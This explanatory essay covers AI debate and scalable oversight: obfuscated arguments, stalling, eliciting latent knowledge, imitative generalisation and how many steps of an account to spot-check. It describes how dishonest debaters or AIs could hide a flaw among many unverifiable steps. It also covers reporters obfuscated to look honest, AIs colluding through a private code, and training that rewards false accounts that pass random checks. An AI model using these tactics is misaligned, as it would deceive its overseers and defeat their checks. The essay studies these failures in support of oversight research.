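The physics debates gave more realistic examples. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they had studied.

Each node in these trees is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the smaller questions are supposed to together establish the dishonest answer above them. In one tree, for example, two "yes" answers are meant to establish that "It speeds up" is correct. A flaw could be a dishonest answer that is clearly worse than the honest one, or a place where the smaller answers don't support the larger one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node. At all the early splits, it was unclear which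 half of the tree contained the mistake.

In the ball-on-a-string tree, the honest debater gave probabilities that spread doubt equally over every part. One reader noticed that someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest arguments about two questions, called "Switch" and "Three bergs". The "Switch" tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The two debaters' probabilities for any leaf differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100% against 96%). A judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater on a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

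Differences this small matter because the probabilities multiply. If an argument needs 30 independent claims and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 29%. At 99% each, it is about 74%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, a judge must be about 99.65% sure of each claim, and few people can tell whether they are 96% or 99.65% sure of a claim about buoyancy.

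The honest "Three bergs" tree had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. If the judge had ruled on one particular node, the honest debater would probably have lost, because they hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it. They would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of air. So a correct argument can fail at a leaf because of poor preparation.

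The team also found obfuscated arguments in debates with looser rules, including one with an explainer and a questioner, much like an examiner questioning an AI. It is less clear how much the tactic helped in these debates, because the looser rules also let a dishonest debater dodge questions or deliberately misread the other side.

### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano compare two situations. In one, an honest debater defends a correct but long and fragile argument against a dishonest critic. In the other, a dishonest debater defends an obfuscated argument against an honest critic.

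| | Correct argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is right | The conclusion is wrong |
| What the defender says | A flaw is unlikely, so trust the argument | A flaw is unlikely, so trust the argument |
| What the critic says | There is probably a flaw, but I can't find it | There is probably a flaw, but I can't find it |
| What the judge finds by checking a step | The step is correct | The step is almost always correct |

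The judge doesn't know what is in the first row, and the next two rows are the same in both columns. The judge can tell the cases apart only by the last row, and only if they happen to check a bad step. Barnes and Christiano add that a judge who could check enough steps to find one hardly needs a debate. Both sides could instead write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of it.

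An honest defender can also reply that if there were a flaw, the opponent would have found it by now. This reply works in the RSA example, but Barnes and Christiano list three ways it can fail. The claim may be untrue, the defender may not know whether it is true, or the defender may know it is true on grounds the judge can't assess, such as an intuition built up over many similar problems.

The judge still needs a rule for doubts that nobody can trace to a specific flaw. Under the 2019 rules, such doubts didn't count, so a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument. If the judge instead rejected every argument that met with such doubts, a dishonest critic could defeat any long argument by expressing them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that she was just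 as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is unusable.

*Iterated amplification*, another proposed way of supervising AI, has the same weakness. It answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones for copies of a model to answer, and nobody can reliably tell a good split from an obfuscated one without working through the whole tree of questions.

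### Why the warning signs fail

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify obfuscated arguments. Length and fragility are not enough, although the recipe produces both. The honest physics trees were also long, and an error in any of many nodes could have undermined them. A judge who rejected every long, fragile argument would reject much of what experts can correctly explain to laypeople.

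These two features still show an examiner that checking a few claims won't settle whether an account is correct, though they don't show that the account is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only when random checks could find its flaws. For that, the argument must either be small or have a conclusion that holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

Another possible sign is an unnatural structure. The dishonest debater in the RSA example didn't come to believe anything by dividing numbers into those above and below X. But requiring debaters to give only the reasons that actually persuaded them would exclude some honest arguments too. Honest debaters may have relied on shortcuts and instincts that mean nothing to the judge, so they have to justify each shortcut or build a longer argument without it. An honest AI explaining an unfamiliar concept to a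 person would probably have to do the same.

A reader of the post suggested starting a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the evidence might be hard to put into words. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy while another will stay clean, and a judge without that experience can't tell whether to trust the feeling. The reply also relaxed the requirement on the dishonest side, whose argument can look suspicious to the opposing expert as long as the expert can't explain why to the judge.

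How suspicious an argument looks also depends on how well the judge knows the field. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might strike her as a bit fishy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. An examiner asking about an unfamiliar internal concept is closer to her position in quantum physics, since nobody has much experience with correct accounts of such concepts.

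### Stalling

A dishonest debater can also win by using up the other side's time. Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed this in a simplified model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Debaters take turns truthfully revealing facts about the world. The judge draws the correct conclusion from each fact but will hear only a fixed number of them.

In Kovařík and Carey's example, the true answer is "yes", but the question depends on a rare problem and an equally rare fix. If the problem is present without the fix, the answer becomes "no". At first the judge rightly ignores both because they are unlikely. Then the dishonest debater truthfully reveals that the problem is present, and the judge's confidence in "yes" drops to zero. The honest debater must use a turn to reveal that the fix is present too. Kovařík and Carey show that a question can contain many such problems, and that each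 may take several facts to explain away. If each objection takes five facts to answer and the honest debater has 20 turns, four objections use up the whole debate.

The honest debater in this example knows the answer to every objection, so a longer debate would solve the problem. Extra turns do little against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater doesn't know what to say in them. If an AI's critic asks the examiner for more time and returns with a specific answer to each point, the problem was probably stalling. If the critic still says only that something must be wrong, the AI's explanation may be obfuscated, or the critic may be mistaken.

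Stalling is also easier to stop. An examiner can limit the number of objections, or require a debater to drop an old objection for each new one. These limits would not help an honest debater find a flaw in an argument tree with a thousand leaves.

### How strong the evidence is

The logic and factoring examples show that obfuscated arguments can exist, but how often people or AIs could build them for ordinary questions is much less certain. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly established this by experiment. They had come up with several arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that someone who practised could get good at producing more. She was pessimistic about the problem but didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced.

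That caution seems right, because this claim is harder to test than the earlier ones. When a debater gets away with using "the iceberg" in two senses, anyone can see the trick by reading the transcript afterwards. To show that an argument is obfuscated, researchers have to show that capable people can't find its flaw, and it is weak evidence if only a few colleagues have tried and failed. A reader asked Barnes and Christiano whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts, and learned that they had not done so systematically.

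The debates were also limited to physics puzzles, and the post names only eight debaters and contractors besides the researchers and their close collaborators. The same reader wondered whether the finding applied only to physics. Another objected that most bad arguments in real life come from clashing worldviews, whose defenders can explain away each contradiction, rather than from a mistake hidden in a long proof. But according to the reply about other experts, people may be naturally bad at this strategy and models could be better at it, so human experiments could also underestimate the problem.

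In their prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The debaters did come across the tactic while trying to win, so finding it doesn't require expertise in cryptography. But they were people, and the team had asked them to look for ways to cheat, so their behaviour can't show how often a model in training would find the same strategy.

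A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in certain circumstances, because the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. That is easy with prime factors but might be hard in other fields, such as translation, where a lie about how to translate a language might soon contradict itself. People might be able to recognise those fields in advance.

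The reply was that weak versions seem common, especially in tasks such as "find me the best X", where more work might always turn up something better. In most of those cases, the critic can win if given more resources than the defender. Factoring is different because finding a factor is so much harder than knowing that one exists, and nobody has yet shown how often this is true of other questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, still listed the problem as an area of active research.

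## Breaking an account of a concept into claims, and where obfuscation enters

Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in debates about icebergs and balls on strings. Those debates did not involve explaining what a pattern inside a model means, so it is still an open question whether the problem carries over to accounts of internal concepts. It does if such accounts can be long and fragile, with a flaw that nobody can locate. An invented example shows how that could happen.

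### A quantity in a waterworks

Suppose a model runs a town's waterworks. It reads the sensors, forecasts the results of different plans for the pumps and chemical doses, and carries out the plan with the best forecast. The model contains a quantity, W, and it favours plans that make W high. A second AI studies the model and tells an engineer that W means "the water is safe". The engineer worries that it may mean "the sensors will read safe". On an ordinary day the sensors are accurate, so these statements are either both true or both false.

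The engineer asks the AI what the account rests on, and it names four claims:

1. W is high when the water is safe.
2. W is low when the water is unsafe but the sensors read safe.
3. The model chooses plans as if W were about the water. For example, it pays for a repair that would make the water cleaner without changing any reading.
4. All of this stays true in conditions the model has never met.

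No single observation settles any of these, so the AI splits each claim into four, and then splits twice more. The four levels hold 4, 16, 64 and 256 claims. The 256 at the bottom are leaves, which the engineer can check directly. One path through the tree looks like this:

- W is low when the water is unsafe but the sensors read safe.
  - It is low when the water contains something the sensors don't measure.
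    - It is low when lead from old pipes gets into the water.
      - It was low in the week when a laboratory found lead in the school's taps.

The other branches under the claim about misleading sensors cover broken sensors, sensors in a cleaner stretch of pipe, and readings that someone altered before they reached the control room.

If W meant "the sensors will read safe", it would be high in all of these cases. All 64 leaves under that claim would be false, and one laboratory report would expose the account. It is much harder to catch a W that follows the water in almost every case but follows the sensors in one unusual kind of case, because only one leaf might be false. If nobody knows which, each of the 256 leaves is about 99.6% likely to be true, and the AI can defend any leaf the engineer picks by saying, correctly, that it is probably true.

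Christiano and colleagues describe how a computation could end up with this sort of rare exception. Suppose training rewards the reporter in the vault example for answering quickly. It could stop as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the vault. It could often stop sooner by accepting any argument that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is, and in ordinary cases this gives the same answer. The shortcut fails when a thief first rigs the camera so well that nobody will ever notice the theft, because the reporter has already answered "safe" by the time the thief takes the diamond.

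One false leaf in 256 probably doesn't matter for a label on a dashboard. People's concepts have exceptions too, and an engineer's idea of safe water surely misses some contaminants. But the model in this example searches for plans that make W high. If W stays high in one kind of case where the water is unsafe, a plan that brings about that case scores as well as one that cleans the water, and it may cost less. A planner that compares millions of plans has a good chance of finding it. This makes the account fragile for an examiner who wants to know whether the model can be left in charge.

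The waterworks case differs somewhat from the physics debates. In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that the conclusion is wrong. A critic of the waterworks account might only have a strong general suspicion, for instance because the developers trained the model to forecast sensor readings and never rewarded it for tracking anything else. The AI that wrote the account may sincerely believe it. Strictly speaking, such an account is an honest mistake with the same structure as an obfuscated argument. In both cases, the engineer has a critic who doubts the whole account but can't fault any part of it.

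### Why a true account can be just as long

The engineer could reject an account for its length if true accounts were never this long. Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step or by generalising from data, and debate checks the step-by-step reasoning. They had hoped that a model's "clever representations" would let it solve huge problems quickly, and that debaters could unpack small parts of those representations for the judge. They later called this hope overly optimistic.

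W is knowledge of the other kind. It may be a single number that the model computes instantly because it was trained on years of records. The model did not reach that number by reasoning about lead, chlorine and pumps, so to justify the label to an engineer, an AI has to construct a chain of reasoning afterwards. Even if W tracks the water's actual condition perfectly, that chain has to cover every way the readings can fail to match it.

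Christiano and colleagues use a toy case to show that a concept people can describe briefly may need a much longer description in an AI's terms. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine people who see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and who talk about objects such as "D", which moves diagonally. The AI models individual cells, so translating "D" into its terms means specifying an exact arrangement of five cells. If a D had five thousand cells, the translation would be a thousand times longer, but the people's description of how a D behaves would hardly change.

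Barnes and Christiano describe two ways this gap can let an obfuscated argument through. Every argument a person could follow may be so unwieldy that even the model couldn't find an error in it if there were one. Or the model may be able to find an error but unable to convince the judge that it can, so the engineer can't rely on the model's assurance that it would have noticed a false leaf.

### How training could favour such accounts

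Obfuscation can arise without any intent to deceive. Suppose trainers reward an AI whenever an examiner accepts its account, and the examiner checks one leaf at random. If 64 of its 256 leaves are bad, a false account fails one time in four. If only one is bad, it fails one time in 256, so training will favour false accounts with a single bad leaf.

Some of that pressure is useful, because an account with one bad leaf is closer to the truth than one with 64. But the pressure weakens as the remaining errors become too rare to find, and it doesn't apply to leaves that the examiner can't judge. If the engineer has no laboratory test for some chemical, training won't penalize an AI for being wrong about W and that chemical, but the AI may lose the engineer's approval if it admits it doesn't know.

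The AI may also be unable to identify where its account fails, like a debater who follows the recipe for obfuscated arguments. This would happen if it inferred the meaning of W from the waterworks' records and the exception never occurred in them.

### Setting two AIs against each other

One remedy would be to have one AI argue that the engineer should accept the account and another argue that the engineer should reject it, with each rewarded for changing the engineer's mind. This looks promising for the diamond in the vault, because the missing fact may be as short as "there is a photograph over the camera lens." Once the opposing AI points this out, the owner can send someone to look.

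The opponent in the waterworks may have nothing so short to point to. The AI bases its account on the fact that the model forecasts well and that, in the model, W behaves like safe water. To give an engineer reasons they can check, the AI has to show that the model represents the waterworks well and that W is the part of the model that represents safety. Showing this takes us back to the tree of 256 leaves and, as in the physics debates, an opponent could raise the same vague doubts about a true account.

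Christiano and colleagues rest their case against debate on a different objection, that even honest assistants may need too much computing. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a 2022 essay whose title abbreviates "eliciting latent knowledge", argues that this is a weak reason to give up on debate. The owner of a diamond isn't competing with anyone and could pay five times as much for a vault that uses debate. Debate could also be used to choose the vault's plans, not only to train the reporter that answers questions about them.

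The essay has a point about cost, and a town might well pay extra for a water system it could trust. But computing cost was the main remaining objection only because Christiano and colleagues had assumed away the other problems. Obfuscated arguments are one of those problems, and spending more on a longer debate wouldn't solve it.

### Asking only what a person can understand

Perhaps the engineer doesn't need to know what W means. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to "narrow elicitation", which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answer would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. "Is the water safe to drink?" is close to such a question. They explicitly exclude the explanation of new concepts. They hope narrow answers are enough for safety, because people who know they are safe can take their time over everything else.

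One example concerns people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the people use that word for whatever causes such a pattern of illness. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma. Both answers would help the people understand what happened at the party, but neither would teach them what a virus is.

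This is a good reply for an engineer who has to decide today whether to open a valve, but it doesn't help an examiner who is asking about the concept itself, which narrow elicitation sets aside. The examiner may have good reason to ask, because the model will keep using W in situations for which nobody has prepared a narrow question.

Splitting the account turns one broad question into 256 narrow ones, but someone still has to show that these are the right 256. Suppose the tree has branches for lead, bacteria, pesticides and solvents, and W does not respond to a parasite that appears on none of them. Then the account is false even though every leaf is true. The engineer could check all 256 leaves without finding the flaw, because it is in the step from the leaves to the conclusion. The same kind of flaw can occur at any of the 85 places where the AI split a claim, counting the account itself.

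### Waiting for a contradiction

It seems reasonable to expect that a lie about translation would soon contradict itself. Someone who insists that the French word for "cat" is "chien" will soon have to explain sentences in which a "chien" barks. Christiano and colleagues followed up this idea by working out what the signs of a false translation might be.

In their example, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some of the vault's plans include a step that looks harmless to people but often lets the camera be corrupted. In 100 such cases, the predictor predicts tampering in 49 and a successful defence in 1, so the camera shows a diamond in about 50.

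The human simulator uses only the pictures. It treats tampering and a successful defence as equally good explanations of a diamond on camera, so in 100 cases it reports each about 25 times and almost never reports both together. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6 of those cases. The lack of overlap suggests that the reporter is inferring the events from the picture. The direct translator reports one event 49 times and the other once, and at those rates chance would make them coincide only about once in 200 cases.

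As with the simpler consistency test, a bad reporter could learn to pass this one. It could find pairs of answers that are suspiciously related and adjust them in the other direction. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They say that their argument is far from watertight, and that there may be a check for which honesty takes much less computing than cheating.

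Others have proposed different checks. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* sort most of the 197 entries by the counterexample that defeats them. Sam Marks won a prize for a test of smoothness. In the example, a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond, raising it twice as fast on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it being raised. The direct translator says "stolen" throughout, while the human simulator abruptly switches to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed.

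Using this in training requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the model's internal activity may not provide one. If a model stored its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" would change the stored text only slightly but its meaning enormously. The engineer at the waterworks has an easier task because they can choose the series. If W tracks the water, it shouldn't jump just because contamination has dropped below what the sensors can detect.

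Christiano and colleagues also raise the more hopeful possibility that a true translation would be obvious once someone found it. They imagine aliens who give us the program that simulates our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules on their own. Given the program and a video of themselves walking around inside it, they might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, because the right match would "click into place". But Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with this, and wanted a description of how people would know that a match was correct. That seems to me the right standard for an examiner too, because a false account that fits everything the engineer has seen would also seem to click.

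### Interpretations that fit too easily

Agreement with known answers is weaker evidence than it looks. In logic, an interpretation of a set of sentences specifies what each word refers to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any set of sentences in first-order logic that doesn't contradict itself has an interpretation in which all of them are true, but that interpretation may not be the one the speaker meant. Similarly, an AI explaining a large network can make many different lists of answers come out true if it may choose which patterns to call "water", "pump" and "safe".

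A rough count shows how much freedom that is. Suppose the engineer knows whether the water was safe in 20 past cases, and the model contains 10 million patterns, each on or off in every case. If the patterns behaved like coin flips, each would have about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 cases, so around ten would match by luck. With 40 cases, it's very unlikely that any single pattern would match by luck. But if an account may combine two patterns, for example with the rule that the water is safe when exactly one of them is on, there are about 50 trillion pairs, and around 45 would match all 40 cases. Real patterns aren't coin flips, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

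Honesty doesn't solve this problem, because an AI can faithfully read its answers off the wrong pattern. Checking more cases will rule out interpretations that match by luck, but it may not rule out "the sensors will read safe", which matches the engineer's records because sensors usually work. To choose between interpretations that fit equally well, the engineer has to look at how the model computes and uses W, which requires experiments on the model.

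### A reporter that hides how it works

One possible solution is to look inside the reporter, the AI that gives the answers. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people think, so several entrants in ARC's contest proposed searching for that description. For example, trainers could give the reporter's internal activity to another model and see whether it helps that model predict people's behaviour. If it does, the reporter is probably a human simulator, and training can penalise it.

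The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered with a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. This reporter gives the same answers as an ordinary simulator, but its workings are so scrambled that nobody can adapt them to any other task. Cryptographers study an extreme form of this, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, and many think it is possible. Outsiders could run a reporter scrambled this way but would learn almost nothing from it beyond its answers. ARC adds that much simpler scrambling would defeat the proposals it received. If an ordinary simulator is much simpler than a direct translator, a scrambled simulator can also be simpler than the translator, so training might still select it.

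In debate, obfuscation means hiding a flaw among many readable steps, but here it means hiding the procedure that produced a reporter's answers. An examiner could face both at once. ARC constructed the obfuscated reporter on paper as a worst case, and the contest results give no evidence that training produces one. The example does show that a penalty for looking like a simulator could favor simulators that are harder to recognize.

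Grading accounts by their usefulness has a related weakness. Some entrants wanted to reward a reporter when its answers helped a second AI, perhaps to predict the first model's internal activity. An engineer might similarly test how well another AI can predict W from the account of it. But the two AIs could come to share a private code, in which the choice of words carries information that people don't see. They could also hide information in the answers to questions the person can't answer, since the person would accept any reply.

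Entrants tried to close these channels by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC replied that observation still doesn't settle some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. When tampering is possible, whether it happened is one of those facts. ARC treated this as a further pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that would fail only under that assumption.

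### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano concluded from obfuscated arguments that if people can't verify case by case what a model has learned from data, they need some reason to trust how it learned. They pointed to an approach Christiano had proposed in *Learning the prior* (2020). A *prior* is a set of judgements about how plausible different explanations are before the data come in. A neural network has an implicit prior, which may be very unlike a person's, and the idea is to replace it with the person's.

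Barnes explained a simplified version, *imitative generalisation*, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A network trained on them may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". It will then fail on new photographs where some huskies stand on grass. A person who had never heard of huskies would still find it more plausible that "husky" means a fluffy, wolf-like dog than a snowy foreground.

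The method searches for a set of instructions, *z*, that would help a person label the pictures. It looks for the *z* that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here *P*(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the instructions *z*. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person who follows them would give label *y* to picture *x*, and the sum runs over all the labelled pictures. "Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies are white at the bottom" explain the labelled pictures equally well, so their sums are equal and the choice depends on which the person finds more plausible. People then use the chosen instructions to label some of the new pictures, and a model learns to imitate their labelling.

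Asking people to score every candidate would take far too long, so models learn to imitate their judgements. Each model only has to handle the kind of case it trained on. People, rather than the network, take the risky step of generalizing from huskies on snow to huskies on grass.

For waterworks or protein folding, written instructions might be impossibly long, so Barnes suggests that *z* could be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". She compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. With text alone, they would have to go through the picture pixel by pixel, but with labelled detectors for ears, tails and fur they could do the job.

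These notes are accounts of internal concepts, and they raise the engineer's problem again. Barnes points out that someone could label the snow detector "husky detector" without losing accuracy on the original photographs. She answers that people would find the label implausible once they saw that ears, tails and fur had no effect on the detector. Similarly, an engineer might doubt the label on W after seeing that W depended only on forecast readings and never on anything at the treatment stage.

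That check works when the relevant part of the network is small enough to inspect. When *z* is too large to read, Barnes hopes that debate or iterated amplification could help people understand it, but obfuscated arguments are a problem for both. She describes the method as more a research proposal than an algorithm, and leaves open whether every network even has a form that people can understand. One encouraging example is OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of what the parts of image-recognition networks respond to. Its creators learned a good deal about telling dog breeds apart by using it, though people start with an advantage in vision.

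A year later, Christiano and colleagues tested imitative generalisation on the vault example and found a counterexample that would remain even if every technical difficulty were solved. The search favours whatever helps people predict best, which may be a model with no concept of a diamond. People using that model could predict the camera's images very accurately and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. The researchers kept imitative generalisation as one ingredient in later plans, including a scheme that would use it to separate an honest translator from the shortcuts a reporter had learned alongside it. They estimated a less than 50% chance that the necessary groundwork would succeed.

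*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a more technical critique, makes strong objections while trying to stay between scepticism and optimism. One is that the parts of *z* can interact in complicated ways, so a person can't judge its plausibility by scoring each part separately. In a comment on the *Notes*, Geoffrey Irving saw two ways for the approach to be safe. The first is that the probabilities people work out from limited combinations of parts might be accurate enough that whatever they miss falls within the safety margin. Otherwise, something like eliciting latent knowledge has to work, so that developers can restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. In the waterworks, this second way would require someone to establish what W means before the model could use it.

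## Deciding how much of an account to check

The engineer at the waterworks has an account that rests on 256 leaves and a critic who can't say which of them is false. The engineer could check some leaves at random, and the number needed depends mostly on how many would have to be false for the account to fail.

### One false leaf or thirty-two

Suppose exactly one of the 256 leaves is false. If the engineer checks *m* different leaves at random, the chance of finding it is *m*/256. Checking 23 leaves finds it 9% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the engineer must check 244 leaves, nearly all of them.

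Now suppose the account fails only if at least 32 leaves, or one in eight, are false. If the account has failed, each random check has at least a 1 in 8 chance of finding a false leaf, so 23 checks have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

| False leaves needed for the account to fail | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 244 |
| 2 | 199 |
| 8 | 79 |
| 32 | About 23 |

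If one leaf in eight has to be false, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the tree. An account with a million leaves would also take about 23 checks, compared with 950,000 if only one leaf had to be false.

A single flaw could be in any of 341 places, including the 85 where the AI split a claim, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 324 of them.

The 95% is the chance of catching a false account, not the chance that an account that passes is true. If nine in ten of an AI's accounts were false, about 31% of those that passed would still be false.

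The arithmetic also holds only if the AI can't influence which leaves the engineer checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organizer checking an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement before the conversation starts, then picks requirements from the list at random to check. The AI's clarifications may help the organizer decide where to look next, but only the checks count as evidence. The organizer can also follow up suspicious entries, as long as the random draws continue.

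### How accurately people judge a leaf

So far the engineer has judged every leaf correctly. Suppose all 256 leaves must be true, and the engineer wants to be 95% sure of the whole account. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one leaf is false is at most the sum of each leaf's chance of being false, whether or not the leaves depend on each other. To keep that sum below 5%, each leaf's chance of being false must average less than 0.05/256, or about 1 in 5,000.

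The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an experiment with film reviews that gives some idea of how well people judge single steps. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Other participants each saw one step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step was judged likely enough to be valid.

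Participants disagreed widely about the same steps. The method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%), using thresholds that Ought chose after seeing the results. It caught 24 of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These trees had about four steps on average.

One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. A leaf about an internal concept could mislead in the same way if the examiner sees only the texts that the AI has picked out. But the engineer may make far fewer mistakes than Ought's participants did, because it is surely easier to judge whether a laboratory found lead in the water than to judge a critic's tone.

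People also struggle with whole claims on unfamiliar subjects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Debates between two AIs raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). An examiner questioning one AI also hears from only one AI, although a leaf should be easier to judge than a whole claim.

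Mistakes can also lead the engineer to reject a true account. Suppose the engineer misjudges one leaf in 20 and rejects the account as soon as a leaf looks false. A completely true account then passes 23 checks only about 31% of the time, and almost never passes 244. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error. Each extra check makes the engineer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one, and sometimes no number of checks keeps both risks low enough.

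If the account can hold despite some false leaves, the engineer can allow for some in the sample. For example, they might check 75 leaves and accept the account if no more than six look false. With the same error rate of one in 20, and independent mistakes, this rule accepts a completely true account about 92% of the time and rejects an account with 32 false leaves about 97% of the time. The engineer can't make this allowance when one false leaf is enough for the account to fail.

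### Small or robust

The arithmetic supports the rule from the physics debates that an argument should be trusted only if it is small enough to check in full or robust enough to hold up despite a few wrong steps. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a more exact version. In their example, an AI claims that most papers in a field support some assumption. If it says that two thirds of them do when most actually don't, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support are miscounted. Checking one of the counted papers at random catches the lie at least one time in four, and 11 checks catch it about 96% of the time. If the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single miscounted paper overturns the majority, so someone has to check all 50.

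They measure this with a number, ρ, which also measures what earlier work on debate called stability. One well-chosen random check has at least a 1/ρ chance of catching a lie. ρ is 4 for the claim about two thirds of the papers, and *n* for a claim that needs all *n* of its subclaims.

In a tree with *d* levels of splitting, the chance of following a lie all the way down to a false leaf may be as low as 1 in ρᵈ. Every claim in the waterworks tree needs all four of the claims below it, so ρ is 4 at each of the four levels, and ρᵈ is 256. Li and colleagues prove that no method of choosing leaves avoids this problem. To be right 95% of the time, both when the account is true and when it is false, the engineer and an honest critic must judge at least 231 leaves between them. The proof assumes that judging a leaf is the only way to learn whether it is true.

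The same limit appears when there is no second AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how to spot-check a single AI when the final answer would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The number of judgements the checker needs then grows roughly as 1/ε. In the paper's protocol for long chains of dependent questions, the AI commits to its answers before it learns which ones will be checked. An examiner can copy this by having the AI write down an answer for every leaf before drawing a sample to check. But if the conclusion depends on every answer, the examiner has to check them all.

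Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce the engineer's mistakes about individual leaves. It would not help if W really does follow the sensors in one unusual kind of case, because five people checking the other 255 leaves would all correctly find them true.

The engineer can also make the account robust by weakening its claim. Testing the claim that W follows the water in at least seven out of eight kinds of case takes about 23 checks, if the engineer judges leaves reliably. This weaker claim may be enough for a dashboard label, but not for leaving the model in charge.

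### The MA limit

*MA*, the class of conclusions that Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could trust when debaters have realistic computing power, is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is all-powerful but may lie. Arthur has limited time and can toss coins. Merlin hands Arthur one written proof, whose length is polynomial in the length of the question. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a fast test with two properties:

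- If the answer is yes, some proof makes Arthur accept with a probability above 2/3.
- If the answer is no, every proof makes Arthur accept with a probability below 1/3.

Arthur can make errors as rare as he likes by repeating the test with new coin tosses and going with the majority.

In the PSPACE debates, the full argument could be exponentially long because nobody had to write it out. The debaters knew which branch contained the mistake and went straight to it. If debaters don't know where the mistake is, somebody has to write out the argument so that others can search for it.

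One reader of the 2020 post made a similar proposal, in which each debater writes out a full argument in advance, in language the judge understands, and the opponent quotes the faulty passages. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined running debates in practice. But the debate then takes time proportional to the length of the argument, and debaters with polynomial time can write only polynomially long arguments. This limits the debate to problems in MA instead of PSPACE. An argument tree that splits four ways at each level has 256 leaves after four levels, which fits on a few pages, but about 10¹⁸ leaves after 30 levels.

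### Letting a critic choose the step

When someone can write out an argument in full, a good critic can save the judge nearly all the work of checking it. *Doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is based on this idea. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument, and the judge checks only the step that her opponent, Bob, disputes. Where the argument calls for human judgement, Alice predicts what a person would say.

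The name refers to less work for both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of *T* steps, each honest debater does work proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge's reading time grows only with log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays fixed at any length. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The result also covers cases where Alice proposes a solution and then argues that it is correct, much as an AI proposes an account and defends it.

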